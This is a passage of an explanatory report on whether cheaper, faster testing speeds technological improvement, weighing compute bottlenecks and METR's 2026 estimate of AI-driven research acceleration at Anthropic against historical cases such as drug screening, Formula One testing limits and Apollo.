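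Larger models may also be necessary to make such discoveries. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the history of algorithmic advances and ran some small tests. In an article published by Epoch AI, the team reports that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Davidson answers that AI progress has several possible routes, including better data and better tools for existing models, and that a bottleneck would have to block all of them.

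Davidson credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an extreme example of how labour could in principle replace compute entirely. Unlimited numbers of AIs could simulate any experiment by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. Davidson acknowledges that this doesn't help in practice. The AIs would run on chips and use far more compute than the experiment they replaced.

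Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that better software could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is fairly close to the sceptics' position, since it leaves at least a 60% chance that it won't happen. They disagree mainly about when compute would start to limit research. If the elasticity is 0.83 or higher, automated research could speed up a great deal before it approached that limit.

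The supply of compute is also growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. A shortage of experiment compute would therefore be more likely to slow an acceleration than to stop progress altogether. But if companies use their new chips to train larger models, each near-frontier experiment will need more compute too, and they may not be able to run more of these experiments than before.

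### Waiting for experiments to finish

Even unlimited chips would not make a long experiment finish instantly, because each training step starts from the result of the previous one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models leave out this kind of constraint. In those models, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. But a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process.

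Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory is one example, because engineers could then test many changes at once. For AI research, the effect depends on how quickly these tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual models still hold.
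- If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough for ordinary steady growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A new copy of an automated researcher needs no training period and can read every other copy's code and results, but copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. In the earlier formula, the gain from a round of testing depends on the number of different candidates. Testing 10,000 proposals that are only minor variations on 100 ideas may therefore yield little more gain than testing 100 candidates.

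The time needed to produce a new model sets a further limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number R that compares how much a gain in AI capability speeds up later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, a small gain grows over successive development cycles. However much research a company does, the growth rate of that gain cannot exceed

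ln R / T

where T is the time before an improvement returns as a better AI researcher. This means that the gain can at most be multiplied by R in each cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. If the cycle takes three months, it can grow fivefold. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from the beginning, but nobody knows how far that can go.

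### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive AI research becomes, in total, when AI improves by a given amount. This lets them avoid choosing a value for the elasticity of substitution. If experiments are a bottleneck, this number should fall as agents become more capable. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it needs no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs.

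They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. In the long run, 1% more research effort therefore gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. Adding one point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency, and so about 15% more research effort.

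The loop sustains itself only if each new point makes research and development at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, one extra point of capability leads to a further 0.6 of a point, then about 0.3, and the gains shrink toward zero.

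The 9% figure is probably too high as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up an engineer's tasks does not speed up the experiments. If the true gain was twofold, the figure would be only 4% per point. But each point now seems to help more than it used to, so the average may understate the effect of the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could soon become so.

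The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different stages of training. The table shows how the threshold changes with the growth rate if the other figures stay the same.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
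| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With tenfold growth, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. That estimate comes from Epoch AI, which also warns that some improvements help only when companies train larger models. If so, efficiency would grow more slowly once compute stopped growing, which would raise the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would also raise it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and any chips running those agents are not available for experiments.

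### Gains where checking is cheap

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some kinds of AI research much more than others. Agents may need only minutes to check a faster way of running a finished model, but a large training run to check a new network design. The gains should therefore be largest where checking takes little time and compute. The results of AlphaEvolve and InnovationEval fit this prediction.

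Uneven gains can produce a brief growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old level, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Making it infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. These figures are the same as for an elasticity of 0.5, because the unimproved process acts as the scarce input. Some programs are also close to a natural limit. If a kernel already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast.

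AI could also improve rapidly at AI research but more slowly at other work. Progress might accelerate in mathematics and much of programming too, because results there are easy to check, but the results of many other jobs are not. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that narrow progress would spread. For example, agents working only on efficiency might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

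### How to measure the elasticity

The most direct test would be an experiment inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the purchasing data, in which companies with more money had more of everything. Because this would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

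Doubling labour may be too small a change to reveal the elasticity. In the formula with equal weights, it raises research by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2. Managers could hardly estimate their progress that precisely, and even a randomized experiment would need many teams to detect the difference. Managers' answers could still show whether the elasticity is close to zero, because then extra researchers would add almost nothing. A tenfold increase distinguishes the three elasticities much better, with gains of 80%, 220% and 330%. Many companies could give a team ten times as many agents, though few could give it ten times as many people.

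Trammell proposes a similar test of how well research can run in parallel. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress over the same fixed period. If the periods differed, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would distort the comparison. The results could show how large a group can get before its agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. If researchers also varied the compute for experiments, they could estimate the elasticity on that problem. They would still need to try the most successful methods on larger models.

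Company accounts could provide evidence without any experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents. An efficient company spends more on whichever input limits its research. In the example with ten times as much labour as compute, experiments would take 91% of research spending at an elasticity of 0.5, but only 24% at an elasticity of 2. If agents become much cheaper and the share spent on experiments keeps rising, experiment compute is probably the bottleneck.

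## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: faster research and its use of compute

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. If AI achieved this without extra experiment compute, then research labour can largely make up for scarce compute. But Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more compute, in which case the finding is weaker evidence of what labour can do alone.

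### METR's estimate

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

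The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
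| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace.

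The index covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. AI agents also do best on tasks with clear answers, so progress on other work may have sped up less.

METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

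Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not publish them. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Halfway through the review, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

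Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

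### Ideas, code and compute

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a critique of METR's assessment, gives the few public details about compute. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months.

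But one researcher METR interviewed reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. According to a third comment, using Claude let people run many more experiments at the same time.

These remarks are compatible with METR's forecast. Even if compute limits research today, research can keep accelerating as long as Anthropic adds chips quickly enough.

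They also suggest how AI changes the cost per test. Suppose an experiment needs $3,000 of a researcher's time to write the code and $1,000 of compute to run it. If AI cuts the coding cost tenfold, to $300, the total falls from $4,000 to $1,300, and the same budget pays for about three times as many experiments. Compute would then make up 77% of the cost instead of 25%. Even if coding became free, the cost would fall only to $1,000, so further gains would have to come from cheaper compute, smaller experiments or better ideas.

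### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. *From capabilities to algorithms.* Training compute grew no faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration in effective training compute. If algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, the total was two. Doubling it to four while compute still contributes one means that algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms had already contributed two thirds of the growth, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because both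 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. *From algorithms to labour.* If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. With compute on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, which gives a factor of four to nine.
3. *Diminishing returns.* Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. AI therefore has to keep adding more labour just to maintain the new pace, and after several months the factor may be about ten.

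Cotra calls the final figure very uncertain. The figure means researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues, because a larger team has to divide the work and coordinate. Ryan Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup serial labour acceleration.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models sped them up about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. But self-reports like this are weak evidence. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median answer was that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt that the gains were even that large. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and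 the framing of its questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted even a fourfold serial acceleration from Claude Mythos, an earlier model.

The second step also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Cotra's formula assumes an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights, the required labour would be about 4.5 to 12 times as much, instead of four to nine times. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, no amount of extra labour alone could make algorithms improve even twice as fast. If AI made them improve two to three times as fast without extra compute, the elasticity must therefore be higher than 0.5. This would be valuable evidence in the dispute over compute bottlenecks, but only if Anthropic's experiment compute stayed on its previous trend.

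### How much extra compute may have contributed

Karthik Tadepalli doubts that it did. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), he points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

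software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each additional chip becomes more useful because there are more ideas to test. If the price of compute stays constant, the company gains most by using K times as much compute. Progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's figure of 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to extra compute and the remaining 20% to other causes.

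The table applies the formula to a case in which algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Labour and compute are relative to what they would have been on their old paths.

| Case | Labour | Experiment compute | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI adds labour, compute stays on its old path | 2.5 | 1 | 1.7 |
| AI adds labour, compute rises to match | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
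| AI achieves the whole gain through labour | 5.3 | 1 | 2.5 |

If compute rose to match, AI needed to make researchers only 2.5 times as productive, not 5.3 times. Tadepalli's account therefore fits the modest gains in METR's survey better than the tenfold speedup Cotra inferred.

How much of the rise from 1 to 2.5 is credited to AI and how much to compute depends partly on why Anthropic bought the extra chips. If it bought them only because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused the whole rise. If revenue from customers would have paid for them anyway, compute was a separate cause. For regulation, the 1.7 matters more, since it is the pace that would remain if a government held experiment compute to its old path. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours rules restricting research compute.

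Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the compute required doubled each year. But Barnett's analysis suggests that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically, because many of the improvements may have needed too little compute for a cap to affect them.

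### The price of extra compute

The assumption that compute has a constant price is the weakest part of Tadepalli's calculation, as the post acknowledges. Anthropic can get more compute for experiments only by buying chips or by taking them from training and paying customers. If each additional chip costs more than the last, the company will buy fewer, and more of the credit for faster research goes back to AI.

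The effect is easy to calculate in the same model. Suppose the price of an extra unit of compute is proportional to the amount used raised to the power g. The company buys compute until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs, and AI's share of the combined gain from labour and compute is then

(0.55 + g) / (1 + g)

A constant price means that g is 0, which gives Tadepalli's 55%. The last column multiplies each share by METR's 80%.

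| Rise in price each time compute doubles | AI's share of the combined gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 100% | 78% | 62% |
| 150% | 81% | 64% |

AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below half only if the price rises by less than about 15% with each doubling, so the headline result is fragile. The weaker claim, that extra compute contributed substantially to the acceleration, is much more robust, because the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain. Barlark reports that if labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, as the interviews suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even if the price quadruples.

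Prices probably have not risen that steeply so far. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore take a larger share of the world's compute and grow faster than the total supply. They can't do this for many more years, and once they no longer can, the price of additional compute may climb. Anthropic's internal price can also rise before the market price does, because a chip moved to experiments can no longer serve customers.

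Tadepalli considers two other ways that AI's share could still be high. First, Anthropic might have been slow to move compute into experiments. But for AI to account for 80% of the combined gain, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if AI companies gave so little attention to how they allocate compute. Second, the exponent for labour might be much higher than 0.55. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the exponent for labour should be lower than 0.55.

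This analysis describes what a well-run company ought to do. Tadepalli does not have figures for how much compute Anthropic used for experiments, so the calculation shows only that extra compute could explain much of the acceleration.

### Work that agents do and work that people keep

Accounts of daily work at AI companies consistently describe agents now doing much of the coding. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its main programs, according to Tom's Hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, the average engineer merged eight times as much code per day as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

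In one of Anthropic's internal tests, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview increased it about 52-fold in April 2026. The task suits agents well because a computer can score it by timing the code. Faster training code also saves compute, so AI labour can ease a shortage of experiment compute as well as worsen it. But the test uses a fixed piece of code, and Anthropic's real training programs probably had less room for improvement.

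Agents have taken over less of the judgement about what to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. But people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. METR's assessment found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might do so soon.

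METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model solved some problems that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on the research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

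Agents take up a growing share of research compute, as they do at OpenAI, so a company also has to decide whether to use its next chip to run another agent or to test ideas from the agents it already has.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be Anthropic's experiment compute for each quarter since 2024. If it kept growing at its earlier rate while algorithms improved two to three times as fast, AI labour accounts for most of the speedup and Cotra's inference holds. If it rose to two or three times the level that rate would have produced, Tadepalli is closer to the truth. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* does for the leading developers, but the total also includes training runs and service to customers. Anthropic has proposed to publish more, and its *Measurements for understanding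 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation and the share of research that AI performs. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. The figures would need to separate experiments from final training runs and from the agents' own use of chips.

Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers would also help, since Cotra infers a speedup of about tenfold and Tadepalli's account needs only two- or threefold. Anthropic could randomly assign staff to do some research tasks with the latest model and others with a much older one. The tasks would have to include choosing and interpreting experiments, because a test of coding alone would exaggerate the effect. Internal waiting times for chips could show how scarce compute has become. If researchers wait longer each month even though the company keeps adding chips, demand for compute is growing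 faster than supply.

A rival explanation is that the training method behind reasoning models started the acceleration, rather than AI labour or experiment compute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced these models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then but had a similar doubling in late 2025, so Anthropic may have started to benefit from the same method later. This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls when it includes other developers. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered at first, but conflicts with METR's judgement that AI is the main cause now.

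The next year of scores may help to separate these explanations. If a change in training method caused Anthropic's jump, its scores should keep rising at about their new rate, as OpenAI's progress continued at a roughly steady rate after its jump in 2024. If AI labour is the main cause and compute does not hold it back, scores should rise faster with each better model. If the gains depend on extra experiment compute, progress should slow when Anthropic can no longer increase its supply of chips so quickly, even if its agents keep improving.

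## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases and leaves out the economic models, which describe testing in general. The pace of improvement has a different unit in almost every row, so the table can't be used to calculate how closely pace follows the cost of a test.

| Case | Cost per test | Cycle time | Fidelity | Does the real outcome later correct the test? | Pace of improvement |
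|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrights' wind tunnel | Scrap materials and the brothers' time | About 420 readings in roughly two weeks | Errors of about 2% in comparisons, plus effects of small scale | Yes, in the next season's glides | From two minutes of gliding in 1900 to at least 700 glides in 1902 |
| Simulated car crashes | Up to 300 processors for 30 hours, instead of a car | About 30 hours | High enough for German regulators to accept some | Yes, in physical crashes | No clear gain in development speed by the late 1990s |
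| Gossamer Condor | Repairs to tubing, wire and film | Hours or days, but two weeks for a wing | Close to 1 | The test is the real thing | Won in about a year a prize on offer since 1959 |
| Starship | A whole rocket, until SpaceX could catch and reuse it | About three months | Close to 1 | The test is the real thing | Orbit on the 14th flight |
| Drug screening | Fell tenfold after the mid-1990s | Short, but human trials take years | Often low, seldom measured | Only for the few drugs tried in people | Drugs per billion dollars fell a hundredfold by 2010, then levelled off |
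| Surrogate endpoints | 23 patients per group instead of 1,330 in one example | Weeks or months instead of years | Weak to moderate in cancer, good for HIV | Sometimes, often late | Five extra months of life per patient from early access to cancer drugs |
| DNA tests of dairy bulls | Forecast to fall by 92% | Age of bulls' fathers fell from 7 years to under 2.5 | 0.42 to 0.85, depending on the trait | Yes, within a few years | Annual genetic gain in yield up 50–100% |
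| Small AI training runs | About 2% of a large run, to compare datasets | Five minutes for the smallest | About 0.8 for datasets | Only for the method chosen | Algorithmic efficiency up about threefold a year |
| Automatic scoring | Five minutes on one chip to 100 hours of computing | Minutes or hours | Almost 1 for proofs and timed code | Often, through held-out tests and use | A kernel 23% faster in days instead of weeks or months |
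| Research at Anthropic | Unpublished | Three months or more to train a leading model | Unpublished | Only for the methods adopted | About twice the earlier pace |

Whether real outcomes corrected the tests is a better guide to speed than how much the tests cost. Drug companies could screen compounds very cheaply and still got fewer drugs for their money, while SpaceX reached orbit with tests that each used a giant rocket. The Wrights, the Condor's builders and dairy breeders soon learned how their choices performed in use, so they would not have followed a misleading test for long. Carmakers are an exception. They checked their simulations against real crashes but still did not clearly develop cars faster.

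These cases are also well known because of how they turned out. Historians write about the Wrights because they succeeded, and economists write about drug research because its decline was so steep. A fairer check would use a large set of technologies chosen without regard to whether they succeeded or failed.

### Designs whose parts affect one another

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the cost of others, as a heavier car engine may need stronger brakes. Let d be the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself. One attempt at improvement works like this:

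1. Pick a part at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that part and all the parts it affects.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of those parts falls. Otherwise, go back to the old version.

After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology follows

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. Suppose γ is 1 and each change affects only one part, whose new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten beats it. At 0.05, only one in twenty does. If each change affects three parts, halving the cost makes the next success eight times as rare, because all three new costs usually have to be low at once.

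| Parts affected by each change | Total attempts needed to halve the cost | Cost after ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10% of the old cost |
| 3 | 8 times as many | 46% |
| 10 | 1,024 times as many | 79% |

The last column also shows that if cheaper tests let a developer make ten times as many attempts, the cost of the simplest design falls by 90%, but the cost of the most complex one falls by only 21%. In many industries, costs fall by about 20% each time total production doubles, which the model predicts when γd is 3.

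When some parts affect more of the design than others, the part hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. Progress then comes in rare, large steps. The model assumes that every test is perfectly accurate and that developers try changes blindly. McNerney and colleagues point out that an intelligent designer should do better.

They did not test the model against data, but Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tested a version of it on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. To estimate how strongly the parts of each technology affect one another, they counted six words in its 100 most-cited patents that tend to appear where inventors describe problems caused by these interactions: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". The words appeared most often in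 aircraft patents and least often in patents for CT scanners.

The rate of improvement was positively correlated with the inverse of the word count, as the model predicts. Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation as strong as the one found (0.56, p = 0.002), but the inverse word count accounts for only about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 technologies and always found a positive correlation. This shows that no single technology produced the result, but the groups are not independent evidence because they came from the same 27 technologies. The word count is also a rough measure. Chemical formulas distorted it so much for genome sequencing that Basnet and Magee left that field out.

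A product with many interacting parts may improve slowly because it usually costs more to test, since engineers have to build and try the whole thing. But in the model, complex designs improve slowly even if every test costs the same, because more of the attempts fail. The patent study cannot separate these two explanations.

### Small units and large ones

A product's size is a better guide to the cost of testing it, since a solar panel is much cheaper to build and break than a nuclear reactor. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compared energy technologies by the size and price of one unit. It measured improvement by the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total installed capacity doubles.

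Technologies with smaller units had higher learning rates, and unit size accounted for 33% of the variation. Wilson and colleagues found the same share when they counted units instead of capacity to remove the savings from building bigger units. The same tendency appears in *Demand technologies show high learning rates*, a chart of 41 technologies from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. At the other extreme, nuclear power had a negative learning rate, meaning its costs rose as the industry gained experience.

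Small units also go through more doublings of the number built. Suppose two products both become 20% cheaper with each doubling. After 500 units, the cost per unit has fallen by about 87%. After a billion, it has fallen by 99.9%.

Small units have other advantages besides cheap tests. Wilson and colleagues found that cheaper units had far fewer parts and wore out sooner, so customers replaced them with newer versions more often. Factories can also mass-produce small units. Larger factories explain over a third of the fall in the cost of solar modules between 2001 and 2012, a saving that did not depend on testing more designs. Building larger units can also lower costs without more design tests. Bigger power stations explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

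Unit size is also a poor guide to the cost of a test when designers rely on surrogates. A pill costs very little to make, but a trial of it can need thousands of patients. An airliner is enormous, but Boeing could use models and simulations to compare wings. The evidence on unit size therefore fits the claim that cheap tests speed up improvement, but it would look much the same if mass production were the main cause.

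### Formula One's limits on testing

Formula One, the motor racing championship, comes closer to an experiment because its rules allow some teams more tests than others. Since 2021, more successful teams have been allowed less wind tunnel and simulation work. The difference was small in the first season and became much larger in 2022, according to *Why F1's revolutionary success handicap could change the sport* (2021).

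FIA's *Section F* (2026), the current rules from the sport's governing body, divides the year into six testing periods. A team's testing allowance depends on its position in the previous championship for the first three periods and in the current championship for the last three.

| Championship position | Share of standard allowance | Wind tunnel runs per period | New shapes simulated per period |
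|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 |
| 4th | 85% | 272 | 1,700 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 2,000 |
| 10th, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 2,300 |

The rules also limit the accuracy of tests. Models can be at most 60% of full size, the wind cannot exceed 50 metres per second, and teams may not use pressurised air, which NACA used. A model at these limits has the same Reynolds number as a full-size car at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour), far below racing speed.

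The tenth team can simulate 64% more shapes than the champion, but how much this helps depends on how teams use their tests. If each team picked the best shape from one large batch, the formula for a single round predicts that the tenth team would gain only about 4% more than the champion. If teams worked in many small rounds, each building on the last, the advantage could approach 64%.

The gap between teams narrowed. The Race's *How F1 teams broke the ground effect era* reports that in 2025 the slowest team was 1.369% slower than the fastest over a single lap, the smallest gap this century, and partly credits the testing limits. But in 2023, Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races despite starting the season with the smallest testing allowance. RacingNews365's *Has F1's sliding scale wind tunnel rule worked?* reports that McLaren's team principal attributed the team's rapid improvement that year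 mainly to reorganising the aerodynamics department.

Several other changes could also have closed the gap. A spending cap began in 2021 too, and new technical rules in 2022 reduced design freedom and required more standard parts. Teams also tend to converge when the rules stay the same for several years, because large improvements become harder to find. Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024) analysed races from 1998 to 2023 in their master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, and found no evidence that the spending cap had made the sport more balanced. They warned that the 2022 rules obscured the cap's effect, and the same problem affects any before-and-after comparison of the testing limits.

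A better study would compare teams that finished the championship in adjacent places, only a few points apart. Such teams should be similar, but the lower one gets a larger allowance. However, each place is worth only five percentage points of allowance. The runner-up therefore gets about 7% more simulations than the champion, which would add only about half a percent more gain in a single round. Random differences between teams would easily hide an effect that small, so Formula One's results so far neither support nor refute the claim that more tests speed up improvement.

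### Apollo's few full flights

The American Moon programme progressed quickly without cheap testing. Its Saturn V rocket was far too expensive to test to failure. Wernher von Braun, who led the team that designed it, recalls in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that engineers expected to need at least ten flights without a crew. They had planned to fly the first stage alone, with water as ballast on top, and to add working upper stages later. Under that plan, the first landing might have come on the 17th flight.

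George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, replaced this plan with "all-up" testing in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963). Even the first flight would use all three working stages and a working spacecraft. Von Braun's team thought this sounded reckless, but Mueller's test was more accurate as well as more ambitious, because a rocket with ballast would have been shorter than the real one, with a different shape and different vibrations.

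In April 1968, rocket problems on the second Saturn V flight prevented NASA from meeting some of the mission's main objectives. The third Saturn V still carried astronauts around the Moon that December, and the sixth carried the first crew to land there, in July 1969.

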